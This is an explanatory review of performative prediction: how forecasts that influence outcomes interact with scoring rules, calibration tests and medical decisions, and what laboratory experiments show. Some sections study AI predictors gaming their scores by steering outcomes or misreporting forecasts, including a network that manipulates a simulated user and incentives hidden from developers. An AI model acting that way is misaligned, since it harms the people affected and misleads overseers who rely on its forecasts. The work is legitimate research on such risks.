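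The logarithmic score breaks the tie. It rules out 0% and 100%, because a forecaster who gives no chance to something that then happens scores minus infinity. The best forecast is about 97.5%, after which the startup succeeds about 94% of the time. The best pessimistic forecast, about 2%, scores slightly worse. The score favors the outcome the founder wants only because the curve happens to bring the outcome a little closer to the forecast near the top than near the bottom.

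Depositors are less lucky in an example by Caspar Oesterheld, Johannes Treutlein, Emery Cooper and Rubi Hudson, from *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*. A newspaper's AI system forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run, and the chance of a run becomes

R(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

Forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would each come true, and 10% and 90% again have the same squared loss of 0.09. But if the system announces that a run is certain, one follows 94.6% of the time, and the loss is only 0.054. Among forecasts that keep the bank fairly safe, the one with the lowest loss is about 3%, which leads to a run 8% of the time and has a loss of 0.078. A system that minimized its squared loss would therefore announce a certain run and very probably cause one.

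### Why extreme forecasts score best

The startup and the bank are examples of a general result about proper scoring rules. Suppose a forecaster reports p and the true probability is q. If S(p, 1) and S(p, 0) are the scores when the event does and doesn't happen, the expected score is

qS(p, 1) + (1 − q)S(p, 0).

For any fixed report, the expected score is a straight line in q. Under a strictly proper rule, the honest report has the highest line at each q, so the honest forecaster's expected score, G(q), follows the upper edge of all these lines. Such an edge is convex, meaning it curves upward like a bowl. Any point on it between two others is lower than at least one of them.

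An accurate forecast that lies between two other accurate forecasts therefore never has the best score of the three. Under the Brier and logarithmic scores, accurate forecasts score better the further they are from 50%. The best-scoring one produces the most predictable outcome, which can be good or bad.

Some proper rules treat the two outcomes alike, but others reward one more than the other. Suppose the founder pays the forecaster the Brier score plus a small bonus if the startup succeeds. The rule is still strictly proper, because a forecaster with no influence can't earn the bonus by changing the report. But a forecaster with influence would now announce 100% rather than 0% to earn it. If the bonus were for failure instead, that forecaster would announce 0%.

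### How inaccurate the best-scoring forecast is

The line for report p touches the bowl at p, so a forecaster who publishes p has an expected score of

G(p) + G′(p)(R(p) − p),

where G′ is the slope of G. At the best forecast strictly between 0% and 100%, a tiny change in p doesn't change this score, which means that

p − R(p) = (slope of R at p) × G′(p)/G″(p),

where G″ measures how sharply the bowl curves. The left side is the forecaster's error. As with squared loss, it can be zero only if R is flat at p or p is at the bottom of the bowl. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that such coincidences almost never happen. If a smooth response is drawn at random from a broad class of distributions, there is no chance that its best-scoring forecast is an accurate one strictly between 0% and 100%. A forecast of exactly 0% or 100% is different, because if it comes true it has a perfect Brier score.

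For the Brier score, G′(p)/G″(p) is p − 0.5, so the error is the strength of the influence multiplied by the forecast's distance from 50%. The best-scoring forecast is too extreme if people follow it and too cautious if they work against it, because understating a likely event then makes it even more likely.

If the best forecast is exactly 0% or 100%, the error can be smaller than this formula gives but not larger. No forecast is more than 50 points from 50%, so the error is at most half the steepest slope of R, or 10 points if that slope is 0.2. The error reaches this limit, for example, when the response is a straight line with a slope of 0.2 and the only accurate forecast is 87.5%. The best-scoring forecast is then 100%, and the event happens 90% of the time when that forecast is made. For the logarithmic score, the limit is lower, at about 0.22 times the steepest slope, or about 4.5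 points for a slope of 0.2.

When Oesterheld and colleagues simulated straight-line responses, these limits were exact for slopes up to 0.5. For steeper slopes the errors became smaller again, because almost any forecast then nearly comes true. Suppose the slope is 0.9 and the only accurate forecast is 60%. The best-scoring forecast is 100%, and the event then happens 96% of the time. This forecast is off by only four points, but it has raised the chance of the event 36 points above the 60% that the accurate forecast would have produced.

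The simulations also covered events with five possible outcomes, and 948 of 1,000 randomly generated straight-line responses gave a result within the time limit. The average gap between the best-scoring forecast and the probabilities it produced was equivalent to shifting about 7 percentage points from one outcome to another. The gap tended to be larger when influence was stronger, but it depended even more on how far the accurate forecast was from giving all five outcomes an equal chance. These are toy models, not based on measurements of how a real public responds.

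### Can a different rule make the forecast accurate?

For a yes-or-no event, the designer can make the error as small as they want by choosing a scoring rule for which G′(p)/G″(p) is small everywhere. For example, if G′(p) = e^(Kp), the ratio is 1/K, so with K = 100 and a slope of at most 1, the error is never more than one percentage point.

The drawback is that the penalties become very uneven. With K = 100, the score penalizes a very small misreport about 17 million times more when the true probability is two thirds than when it is one half. A model trained on such a score might learn almost nothing about events near 50%. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every rule with a similar guarantee has this defect, and that with three or more outcomes no proper rule can make the error arbitrarily small.

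The exponential rule also leaves the forecaster with an interest in the outcome, because it rewards the highest accurate forecast, whatever the event is. If asked for the startup's chance of success, a forecaster under this rule would announce about 92.5%, and the startup would succeed about 92% of the time. If asked for its chance of failure, the forecaster would announce about 91%, and the startup would fail about 91% of the time. Both forecasts are nearly accurate, and whether the founder is likely to succeed depends only on how the question is worded.

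A forecaster can also improve its score by influencing a choice. Suppose an investor will back whichever of two companies has the higher forecast, and their true chances of success are 50% and 25%. The forecasts affect which company the investor backs, but not either company's chance of success. An honest forecaster leads the investor to back the first company and has an expected squared loss of 0.25. A forecaster who claims that the first company has only a 20% chance leads the investor to back the second instead, which reduces the expected loss to about 0.19.

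The investor can check only the forecast for the company they backed. That forecast, 25%, is correct, and nobody ever tests the false one. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* adapts this example from earlier work and proves that ordinary scoring rules can't reward accuracy in every case of this kind, even when a correct forecast is certain to exist.

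### Would a trained predictor behave this way?

The discussion so far has assumed a forecaster that deliberately looks for the best score, but researchers disagree about whether machine learning would produce one. Much of the informal debate took place on the forum LessWrong, where Abram Demski posted a short story, "The Parable of Predict-O-Matic", in 2019. In the story, people begin to worry that a general-purpose prediction machine, built only to minimize its errors, could do so by making self-fulfilling prophecies.

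Stuart Armstrong argues in *Predicting perverse donors* that people expect the world with a prediction to look much like the world without it, but this is true only if the prediction hardly changes what they do. A predictor can't act directly, yet it could cause people to do things they would never otherwise have considered. Armstrong thinks that whether it would do so depends on how self-confirming such exotic predictions are compared with mundane ones, and on whether the system can search widely enough to find them.

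The main reply is that ordinary training gives a model no credit for its influence. Most models learn by gradient descent, which repeatedly nudges the parameters in the direction that reduces the loss. For a single forecast under squared loss, the full effect of raising p slightly is

2(p − R(p)) + (slope of R) × (1 − 2p).

The first term is the effect of learning, and the second is the effect of steering. A standard training program treats the recorded outcome as a fixed number, so it calculates only the first term. At a startup forecast of 90%, the first term is zero and training stops. The second term is about −0.63, so a forecaster who took it into account would keep raising the forecast toward 100%.

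On this account, ordinary training works like the gradual retraining described in the previous section and leads to an accurate forecast. Oesterheld and colleagues consider such a predictor likely to be safer than one that maximizes its score, because it reports what it believes and doesn't select the outcome for any purpose. They find a similar result in prediction markets, where the price settles close to a self-consistent forecast if each trader has little weight.

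### Experiments on hidden incentives

The reply covers only the part of training that treats outcomes as fixed. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, tested what happens when developers add other methods. Auto-induced distributional shift is their name for a change in a system's data that the system itself causes. They call an incentive hidden if exploiting it would improve performance but the learning method doesn't lead the system to do so.

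In one test, a system had to predict two random quantities, each with an average of zero, so the best honest prediction was zero for both. But if the system predicted more than 0.5 for the second quantity, the first stopped varying at the next step. A system could therefore make its later task easier by accepting a larger error now. Systems trained by ordinary gradient descent almost never did this.

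The result changed when Krueger and colleagues added population-based training, a common way of tuning models. This method trains many copies side by side, regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth, and varies their learning rates. Large populations often learned to make the false prediction. The measure of performance was the same and each copy still treated its data as given, but selection between copies favored those that had made their own data easier to predict.

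A second test used a game in which cooperating reduced a system's immediate reward by half a point and raised its reward in the next round by a full point. The researchers set the systems to count only the immediate reward, so they should never have cooperated. Q-learning, a method that estimates the value of each action from the rewards observed after it, still cooperated about 80 to 90% of the time in three of five runs, without any selection between copies. A system that usually repeats its last action tends to be cooperating when the reward for its previous cooperation arrives, so it can wrongly attribute that reward to its current action.

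The third experiment simulated a news site where showing an article raised users' interest in similar ones, and users who disliked the top article visited less often. These effects were built into the simulation, so every recommender changed its audience to some extent. Those with population-based training became accurate sooner and changed users' interests and the mix of users faster. After a few hundred steps, usually only one type of user was left. The extra change appeared only in recommenders with accuracy above 60%, which suggests that less accurate ones couldn't exploit these effects.

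In *Joint Scoring Rules*, Hudson (2024) tested the other half of the reply by deliberately giving a model credit for its influence. A small neural network predicted the results of eight possible actions, and a simulated user used those predictions to choose between the actions. The network became very accurate about the actions the user chose. Its accuracy across all eight rose at first and then fell sharply, and the user's payoff stopped improving. The network had learned to steer the user toward predictable actions by mispredicting the results of the others. When Hudson continued the training without credit for influence, the manipulation declined.

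Both sets of experiments used small artificial problems. They support the claim that ordinary gradient descent ignores a forecast's influence on the outcome, but they also show that a developer could easily lose that protection by accident.

### Language models trained on scores

The question becomes more practical in reinforcement learning, where a model tries several answers and the training program makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. If each answer were a published forecast with its own consequences, a forecast that made the world more predictable would earn a higher score, and the model would learn to repeat it. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that such methods can lead to the best-scoring forecast instead of an accurate one.

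Developers already train language models to forecast in roughly this way. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) describes an experiment that trained GPT-OSS-120b separately with each of five proper scoring rules as the reward, holding everything else constant. Most of the resulting models forecast better than the original. They also differed in calibration and in how much of the probability scale they used, although in theory all five rules reward the same honest report. The choice of rule therefore affected the forecasts even though the forecasts had no influence on events.

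The training questions came from news events that had already resolved, so no forecast could have affected the answer. Even on live questions, the method would not necessarily reward forecasts for influencing the outcome. It compares several forecasts for the same question, and if the developer scores them all against one outcome, none gains an advantage over the others by making that outcome more predictable. The method would reward influence if it also compared scores across outcomes that different published forecasts had caused.

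Hudson lists ways a model could exploit its influence even if training never rewarded it for doing so. For example, it might have learned to search for the forecast with the best expected score, and keep doing so after deployment, when its forecasts do affect events. It might equally have learned to report whatever it believes will happen. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest that such a model would look for a forecast that it would still expect to come true after people had read it. We can't tell from a model's answers to past questions which of the two it learned, because a forecaster without influence gets the best expected score by reporting exactly what it believes.

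## Do real groups settle on different outcomes when given different forecasts?

The theory of global games gives a reason to doubt that people will settle on whichever forecast they read when two forecasts could each come true. In a global game, each person has a slightly different estimate of the payoffs, and this alone can reduce several possible outcomes to one.

### How private information can leave one outcome

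The argument comes from *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection* (van Damme and Carlsson, 1993), which covers two-player games. Stephen Morris and Hyun Song Shin applied it to currency attacks in 1998, and their survey, *Global Games* (2000), includes a version with many players.

Suppose that many people each decide whether to invest in a project. Those who stay out get 0. Those who invest get

v − 1 + l,

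where v is the project's value and l is the share of people who invest. If everyone knows that v is 0.6, investing pays as long as more than 40% of the others invest. A forecast that everyone will invest and a forecast that nobody will would therefore both come true. Each person gets 0.6 in the first case and 0 in the second.

Now suppose that nobody knows v exactly. Each person has a private estimate, which equals v plus a random error with a standard deviation of 0.1, and no other information about v. People can then rule out choices step by step:

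1. Someone whose estimate is above 1 invests even if nobody else does. Someone whose estimate is below 0 stays out even if everyone else invests.
2. Someone whose estimate is 0.9 expects about 24% of the others to have estimates above 1 and therefore to invest. Investing then pays at least 0.9 − 1 + 0.24 = 0.14 on average, so this person invests too. So does anyone with an estimate above about 0.85.
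3. Everyone can work this out. Someone whose estimate is 0.8 now expects everyone above 0.85 to invest, which is enough to make investing worthwhile. The limit falls to 0.75, then 0.69, then 0.64, and approaches 0.5.
4. The same reasoning from the other end shows that people with estimates below 0.15 stay out, then people below 0.25, and this limit rises toward 0.5.

The only rule left is to invest if your estimate is above 0.5. This rule stays the same however small the errors are. If v is 0.6 and the errors are tiny, almost everyone invests. None of the steps depends on a newspaper's forecast, so a forecast that nobody will invest would be false unless readers took it as information about v.

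Under this rule, people act as if every value of l from 0 to 1 were equally likely, so they expect half of the others to invest. In a game with two players and two actions, this leads to the risk-dominant equilibrium. Van Damme and Carlsson proved that only this equilibrium remains as the errors shrink.

### How a public signal can bring the others back

The argument works only if people have little information in common. Morris and Shin therefore add a public estimate, y, which everyone sees and knows that everyone else sees. Let σ be the standard deviation of the errors in the private estimates and τ that of the error in the public one. Several equilibria exist for some values of y if

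(σ²/τ⁴) × (σ² + τ²)/(σ² + 2τ²) > 2π,

and otherwise there is only one.

A more precise public estimate has a smaller τ, which makes the left side larger. If σ is 0.1, several equilibria become possible once τ falls below about 0.17. If σ is 0.01, the limit for τ is about 0.05, so a public estimate can have errors five times as large as the private ones and still make several equilibria possible. This is because the public estimate gives people information about each other as well as about v.

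Suppose that σ is 0.1, τ is 0.15 and the public estimate is 0.5. Each person might then invest whenever they expect v to be above about 0.07, or only when they expect it to be above about 0.93. Each rule is the best one to follow if everyone else follows it. But if the public estimate is below about 0.45 or above about 0.55, there is only one equilibrium.

Public information can also affect what people do when there is only one equilibrium. With τ at 0.2 and a low public estimate of one third, people invest only if they expect v to be at least 0.82, rather than 0.5. Those who privately expect a good project still worry that the public estimate will discourage others from investing.

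A public forecast of behavior resembles y because everyone sees it and can expect others to react. But y is an estimate of the project's value, v, and the forecast is about what people will do. The forecast changes people's view of v only if they think the forecaster knows something about v. Economists call a public signal with no such information a sunspot. A sunspot can help people choose between several equilibria, but they have no reason to follow it if there is only one.

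In this model, an accurate forecaster could also make more than one outcome possible again by publishing a forecast. If v is 0.55 and people have only their private estimates, with σ at 0.1, then 69% of them have estimates above 0.5 and invest. If a forecaster worked this out in advance and published 69%, anyone who understood the model could calculate v from it. Everyone would then know that v is 0.55, so either everyone or nobody could invest. The forecast of 69% would be wrong, because people who expected that many others to invest would all invest.

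We can't tell from theory alone whether a forecast will determine the outcome, because that depends on what people know, what they believe about each other and how they respond to risk.

### Polls in three-candidate elections

An election with three candidates can have several possible results even if everyone's preferences are known. Suppose that 30 voters prefer A and then B, 30 prefer B and then A, and 40 prefer C. If everyone votes for their favorite, C wins with 40 votes, although 60 voters prefer both A and B to C. If B's supporters expect A to be stronger, they can switch to A, who then wins by 60 to 40. B can win in the same way if A's supporters expect B to be stronger and switch.

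Forsythe, Myerson and colleagues (1993), in *An Experiment on Coordination in Multi-Candidate Elections*, ran elections of this kind in a laboratory and paid participants according to who won. The candidate in C's position won significantly less often when there was a poll before the vote. The winner was usually whichever of the two majority candidates came first on the poll and the ballot. When the same group voted repeatedly, these two candidates often took turns winning.

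Polls therefore made the majority better off and C's supporters worse off. They worked partly by giving voters a shared reference point, since even the order of the names helped to decide the winner. But a poll differs from an outside forecast because the voters produce it themselves. In a follow-up, *An Experimental Study of Voting Rules and Polls in Three-Candidate Elections* (Forsythe, Myerson and colleagues, 1996), participants seemed to answer polls and vote strategically. By the end of a series of elections, most votes fitted a single equilibrium, but the equilibrium varied between groups.

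A poll of first preferences can also be self-defeating. In the example, it would show C ahead by 40 to 30 to 30, a result that 60 voters want to prevent.

### Random forecasts of prices

An experimenter can separate the effect of a forecast from the effect of information by publishing forecasts at random. In *Sunspots in the Laboratory*, Duffy and Fisher (2005) announced a randomly chosen forecast of either a high or a low price in a market with five buyers and five sellers, where both prices were possible equilibria.

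The groups always followed the announcements in a call market, where traders submit orders without seeing anyone else's and all trades then take place at one price. They did so only occasionally in a double auction, where traders had less need of a forecast because they could watch bids and offers arrive.

The forecasts in the call market came true even though they contained no information about supply or demand. Neither price was better for everyone, so each forecast moved money from some traders to others. Wording also mattered, because people had to agree on what an announcement meant for their choices.

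In other experiments, one outcome is better for everybody. In *Are Sunspots Learnable?* (2018), Arifovic, Evans and Kostyshyna studied an economy in which each firm becomes more productive when others employ more people. Some groups moved between high and low employment as random announcements changed, even though low employment meant lower profits. Other groups appeared to settle at one level.

### Random forecasts of a bank run

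A bank run is the clearest test of whether forecasts can make a whole group better or worse off. In *Do Sunspots Matter?* (Arifovic and Jiang, 2014), ten people each had one experimental dollar in a bank and chose in every round whether to withdraw it or wait. The bank promised a fixed payment to those who withdrew, then doubled whatever was left and divided it among those who waited. If too many withdrew, those who withdrew shared the bank's money equally and those who waited got nothing.

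With a promised payment of 1.54, waiting and withdrawing pay the same if three people withdraw. Waiting pays more than withdrawing if fewer than three withdraw, and less if more than three do. Everyone gets 2 if all ten wait and 1 if all ten withdraw.

At the start of each round, everyone saw the same forecast, either that three or more people would withdraw or that three or fewer would. The instructions said that the forecasts were random and that the experimenters knew no better than the participants. But the session began with six practice rounds in which the researchers fixed the number of withdrawals so that the forecasts came true. Fifty paid rounds followed.

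Arifovic and Jiang ran six sessions at each of three promised payments, adjusting the number in the forecast to match the payment. In theory, both a run and no run are equilibria at all three payments.

| Promised payment for withdrawing | Share who must wait for waiting to pay as well as withdrawing | Average withdrawals after a forecast of few | Average withdrawals after a forecast of many |
|---|---|---|---|
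| 1.11 | 20% | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| 1.54 | 70% | 3.3 | 8.4 |
| 1.82 | 90% | 8.1 | 8.8 |

The forecasts had a large effect only at the middle payment, where depositors in four of the six sessions followed them throughout. In those four sessions, an average of between 0.4 and 2.1 people withdrew after a forecast of few withdrawals, depending on the session, and about 8 withdrew after a forecast of many. Both forecasts usually came true, but the average payoff was roughly 1.7 to 1.9 after the low forecast and only a little more than 1 after the high one.

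In the other two sessions, people followed the forecasts at first. Later, too few went back to waiting when the forecast was low, and both groups ended in a permanent run.

At a payment of 1.11, almost everyone waited whatever the forecast, and at 1.82 almost everyone withdrew. Arifovic and Jiang attribute this to how sure people were of what the others would do. At 1.11, waiting pays off if only two of the ten people wait, so few worry about a run. At 1.82, nine have to wait, and few trust the rest of the group to do so. People looked to the forecast when they had no strong expectation of their own, so having two equilibria in theory was not enough for the forecast to affect what they did.

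These results don't contradict the argument from private information, because everyone in the experiment had the same payoff table. Real depositors have different impressions of how sound their bank is, which could make a random forecast less influential.

### What happens in larger groups

Banks usually have many more than ten depositors. In *Ten Isn't Large!*, Arifovic, Hommes and colleagues (2020) recruited 1,246 people and linked laboratories in Amsterdam and Valencia to compare groups of ten with groups of 78 to 90. They used promised payments of 1.54 and 1.33, and counted a group as having settled on an outcome if at least 80% of its members acted in line with it in the last ten rounds.

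| Promised payment | Group size | Settled on waiting | Settled on withdrawing | Settled on following the forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.54 | 10 | 5 groups | 5 groups | 2 groups |
| 1.54 | 78 to 90 | none | 8 groups | none |
| 1.33 | 10 | 6 groups | none | none |
| 1.33 | 78 to 90 | 4 groups | none | none |

No large group settled on following the forecasts. One followed them for the first few changes, but in round 39 too few people went back to waiting, and the group ended in a run.

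Even the groups of ten responded less than in the earlier study. Six of the twelve with a payment of 1.54 saw forecasts that changed about as rarely as they had in that study, and none of the six settled on following them, compared with four of six before. The two groups that did follow the forecasts saw ones that were equally likely to be high or low each round. A forecast therefore sometimes determines the outcome, but there were too few groups to say how often.

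The forecasts may still have influenced how people started. With a payment of 1.54, about two thirds withdrew in the first paid round if the forecast was high, and between 23% and 31% if it was low. Withdrawing becomes the better choice once 30% withdraw, so the first group started well above that level and the second started below it or just above it. But the large groups ended in a run after either start.

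Arifovic and colleagues suggest two reasons. First, people find a large group harder to predict and so prefer the safe choice. Between 16% and 22% of participants in the large groups with a payment of 1.54 said they first withdrew because it was safer, while hardly anyone in the small groups did. Second, one person in a group of ten can change the share of withdrawals by ten percentage points, which may be enough to bring the group back below 30%, whereas one person among 80 can't. The experiment was not designed to show which reason matters more.

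The results only partly fit the theory of global games. A depositor who considered every number of withdrawals equally likely would withdraw at both payments, 1.33 and 1.54. At 1.33, for example, withdrawing would pay about 1.3 on average and waiting about 1.1. All eight large groups withdrew when the payment was 1.54, but all ten groups waited when it was 1.33. According to *Global Games with Strategic Substitutes*, other experiments strongly support this way of predicting which equilibrium people choose.

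### False popularity

People can also treat a popularity ranking as a forecast of what others will like. For *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts set up a website where 14,341 people could download songs they didn't know. Some participants could see how often earlier ones had downloaded each song. The researchers divided these participants into parallel groups that started with the same songs and no downloads. The stronger the social influence, the less predictable a song's success became. The best songs rarely did badly, so quality limited how much a song's popularity could differ between groups.

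*Leading the Herd Astray* (Salganik and Watts, 2008) describes an experiment that reversed the true ranking in a similar market with 12,207 participants, so that the most popular songs appeared to be the least popular and vice versa. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time. The false ranking as a whole did not, partly because the very best songs regained their popularity. People also downloaded fewer songs overall, which suggests that the false ranking left them less satisfied.

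*Self Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes* describes how such a recovery can happen. If enough people ignore the ranking and choose the better option, they raise its popularity, which gives later people another reason to choose it. In terms of forecasts, the response has to stay above the diagonal until the better option leads. Depositors can't recover from a bank run this way, because anyone who waits while others withdraw loses everything. A false forecast can therefore lead people further astray when a person who ignores it alone does badly.

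A false forecast can also affect people's welfare without coming true. In *Forecasted economic change and the self-fulfilling prophecy in economic decision-making* (Petropoulos Petalas, van Schie and Hendriks Vettehen, 2017), 40 people played a game in which they earned money by inflating a virtual balloon but risked bursting it. Messages that the odds might soon get better or worse changed how much risk people took and how much they earned, although the odds never changed. Each person played alone, so the messages could not affect which outcome a group settled on.

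### From random forecasts to trained ones

The forecasts and rankings in these experiments were random or deliberately false, except for the real download counts in the first music market and the polls. The experiments therefore show that published information can affect which outcome a group settles on, but not that a predictor trained to be accurate has done so. A trained predictor might have more influence, because people have a reason to believe it. But the practice rounds in the bank-run experiments taught people to expect the forecasts to come true, which may have made random forecasts unusually persuasive.

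The bank-run results do suggest that, if depositors responded in the same way to a retrained forecaster, the first forecast would affect the eventual outcome only where both a high and a low forecast could come true in practice. In the four sessions where depositors followed the forecasts throughout, a forecaster who kept publishing whatever had just happened would probably have stayed with the first forecast, whether it was high or low. With a payment of 1.82, a forecaster who started with a low forecast would have seen about eight people withdraw and changed to a high one.

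### Evidence from outside the laboratory

Many real crises are suggestive, but few are clear tests of whether a forecast changed the outcome. On June 26, 2008, the American senator Charles Schumer released a letter in which he questioned whether the bank IndyMac would survive. According to Arifovic and Jiang, people blamed the letter for panic among the bank's depositors. IndyMac failed the following month. However, the bank might have failed anyway, and we can't observe what its depositors would have done without the letter.

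Researchers usually look for self-fulfilling panics statistically by predicting crises from measures of economic health and treating whatever remains unexplained as possible evidence of panic. Calomiris and Mason found that such measures explained bank failures well in three crises of the Great Depression between 1930 and 1931, but did not explain a large rise in the risk of failure in early 1933. That rise could have been a panic, or the measures could have missed a real weakness that depositors knew about. Arifovic and Jiang cite a survey in which the economist Itay Goldstein says that the ideal evidence would show people changing their choices because of what they believed others would do. Field data seldom include those beliefs.

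Evidence from politicians' statements is similarly hard to interpret. Between January 2009 and October 2011, the extra interest that Greece, Ireland and Portugal paid over Germany tended to rise after more negative statements and fall after more positive ones. Investors may have reacted to how they expected other investors to react, but they may also have learned something about the countries' finances.

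Advertising offers indirect evidence that making information public matters in itself. Morris and Shin describe a study by Chwe, who found that advertisers paid more per viewer to reach the audience of the Super Bowl, the American football final. The companies that paid this premium mainly sold products that people prefer to buy if others do, such as computers that work with other people's. Viewers of a Super Bowl advertisement know that millions of others have seen it. The study supports the idea that public information helps people coordinate, but it doesn't compare the effects of two different forecasts.

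Random assignment can show what caused an outcome. The Living Library's *Social Influence Bias* summarizes an experiment on a real website in which researchers added false positive or negative votes to users' contributions. A false positive vote made further positive votes 32% more likely and raised final ratings by 25% on average. Users corrected the false negative votes, which therefore did not have the same lasting effect. A vote expresses an opinion rather than a forecast, but researchers could use the same design to test forecasts by showing different ones to otherwise similar groups.

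## Can calibration and accuracy tests reveal a harmful outcome?

Developers usually check a deployed predictor by comparing its predictions with what happened next. In Heitzig's startup example, a system that always announces 10% and one that always announces 90% would both pass because they are perfectly calibrated, meaning their stated probabilities match the observed frequencies.

Stricter tests can find errors that an overall average hides, but they too use only data that the deployed predictor produced.

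### Calibration within many groups

A newspaper that publishes a 37.5% chance of selling out for two equally large groups of shops is right on average, even if one group sells out 17.5% of the time and the other 57.5%. Multicalibration rules out errors like this by requiring a predictor's probabilities to match the observed frequencies within each of many groups as well as overall.

Perdomo defines this for predictors that influence outcomes. Let x stand for a person's features, p for the prediction they receive and y for the outcome, which is 1 or 0. A test is a function c(x, p) that gives each case a weight between −1 and 1. The predictor passes to within a tolerance ε if the weighted average error,

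E[c(x, p)(y − p)],

lies between −ε and ε on the data that the predictor's own deployment produces. If every case has a weight of 1, the test only compares the average prediction with the average outcome, and the newspaper passes. If the first group of shops has a weight of 1 and the second a weight of 0, the result is half of 0.175 − 0.375, or −0.1, and the newspaper fails.

When a predictor passes enough of these tests, the data look as if it had no influence on the outcomes. Suppose we replaced each yes-or-no outcome with the toss of a biased coin that lands on "yes" with the predicted probability. The predictor passes the tests exactly when a matching set of checks can't distinguish the real data from the coin tosses. Perdomo notes that an observer might conclude that the predictor was simply very good and wasn't affecting anything.

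### Finding a predictor that passes

Perdomo proves that a forecaster can efficiently find a multicalibrated predictor however predictions influence outcomes, as long as the predictions don't also change people's features. The proof uses online algorithms that work even when an opponent sees each prediction and then picks the outcome that makes it look worst, so they also work when people merely react to predictions.

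One of these algorithms, called K29, chooses each forecast as follows:

1. For every forecast it could give next, it adds up its past errors, y − p, giving the most weight to similar people who received similar forecasts.
2. If this total is positive even for a forecast of 1, it forecasts 1. If the total is negative even for a forecast of 0, it forecasts 0.
3. Otherwise the total is positive at 0 and negative at 1, so it must be zero somewhere in between, and the algorithm gives that forecast.

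The next error therefore either offsets the past errors or comes when they sum to zero. Step 3 relies on the intermediate value theorem, as the 1954 proof did, but now the algorithm's running total, which the forecaster designs, has to be continuous, while people's response to the forecast can jump by any amount.

After n people, the forecaster has n prediction rules and picks one at random for each new person. The test errors shrink roughly in proportion to 1/√n. With a hundred tests and a million people, Perdomo's bound guarantees with 95% confidence that every test error is within about 0.021 of zero.

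As noted earlier, passing suitable calibration tests also makes a predictor performatively stable. To see why, suppose that a rival model would have predicted h for someone who received p. The difference between their squared losses is

(y − h)² − (y − p)² = (p − h)² + 2(y − p)(p − h).

If the tests include p and h as weights, the last term averages to zero. The term before it can't be negative, so the rival's average loss on these data is at least as high.

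### A calibrated forecast with almost the highest loss

Perdomo gives an example in which passing the tests is compatible with very poor predictions. There are no features, and the response is

R(p) = p + 0.01 if p is at most 0.5, and R(p) = p − 0.01 if p is above 0.5.

No single forecast comes true, because the resulting frequency jumps from above the forecast to below it at one half, without ever equaling it. A forecast of 50% leads to a frequency of 51%, and a forecast of 51% leads to 50%. A forecaster who always publishes the same number is therefore wrong by one percentage point on average.

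Randomizing removes this error. Suppose the forecaster tosses a fair coin each time and publishes either 50% or 50.1%. The event happens 51% of the time after the first forecast and 49.1% after the second, so the average forecast and the average outcome are both 50.05%. For any test c, the weighted average error is

0.005 × [c(0.5) − c(0.501)].

If c is continuous, its two values get closer together as the two forecasts do. The forecaster can pass any continuous test to within any tolerance by replacing 50.1% with 50.01%, 50.001% and so on.

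This mixture has a squared loss of about 0.25. The highest loss any forecast can have here is 0.2501, at 49% and 51%. If the forecaster instead announced 0%, the event would happen 1% of the time, and if they announced 100%, it would happen 99% of the time, so either forecast would have a loss of only 0.01.

If the event is a patient's recovery, almost everyone recovers after an announcement of 100%, half do under the calibrated mixture, and almost nobody does after an announcement of 0%. The squared loss is the same for the announcements of 100% and 0%, although they lead to the best and worst outcomes. Calibration tests with a tolerance of one percentage point don't distinguish them either, because every forecast in this example passes.

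Perdomo's introduction states the result for all bounded tests, but the proof covers only tests that are continuous in the forecast. A test restricted to forecasts of exactly 50% would detect the one-point error. Continuous tests can miss much larger errors, such as the 50-point errors in the earlier example, where a coin toss decides whether the forecast is 50% or a number just below it.

The high loss doesn't depend on the jump or on randomizing. If R(p) = p, every forecast comes true. A forecast of 50% then passes every possible test but has a loss of 0.25, while forecasts of 0% and 100% have no loss.

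### Withholding a treatment that works

Predictions can also look better because doctors acted on them and patients died. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical medical center that wants to spare patients with end-stage cancer unnecessary radiotherapy. The center trains a model to predict six-month survival from tumor growth rate, then treats only patients with a good predicted outcome. Patients with fast-growing tumors die sooner on average, so they no longer get radiotherapy, even though it works better on fast-growing tumors.

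Suppose there are 100 patients with each kind of tumor, and the center gives radiotherapy to those whose predicted chance of survival is above 50%. Among patients with slow-growing tumors, 60% survive with or without radiotherapy. Among those with fast-growing tumors, 40% survive with it and 20% survive without it.

| | Everyone treated | Model guides treatment | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
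| Predicted survival, slow-growing | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Predicted survival, fast-growing | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| Actual survival, slow-growing | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Actual survival, fast-growing | 40% | 20% | 20% |
| Survivors out of 200 | 100 | 80 | 80 |
| AUC | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Squared loss | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.20 |

AUC is a common measure of how well a model distinguishes people with different outcomes. Here it is the chance that a randomly chosen survivor had a higher predicted survival than a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1.

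Twenty more patients die within six months once the model guides treatment, yet both its AUC and its squared loss improve. A calibration check would at first reveal a problem, because the model predicts 40% survival for patients with fast-growing tumors and only 20% survive. Their survival rate was 40% when everyone had radiotherapy, so the gap equals the drop in survival caused by not treating them. Retraining then lowers the prediction to 20%, which removes the calibration error, but the extra deaths continue because the center still doesn't treat these patients.

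With a cut-off of 30% instead of 50%, either of two predictions for fast-growing tumors would come true. If the predicted chance of survival were 40%, patients would get radiotherapy and 40% would survive. If it were 20%, they would not get radiotherapy and 20% would survive.

*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar hypothetical case involving ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to a patient's blood outside the body. A model predicts 9% survival for stem-cell transplant patients with severe lung failure, and the hospital doesn't offer ECMO to anyone below 10%. The patients die, and the retrained model predicts 0%. If ECMO later improved enough to save such patients, the hospital's data wouldn't show the improvement, because none of them would receive ECMO.

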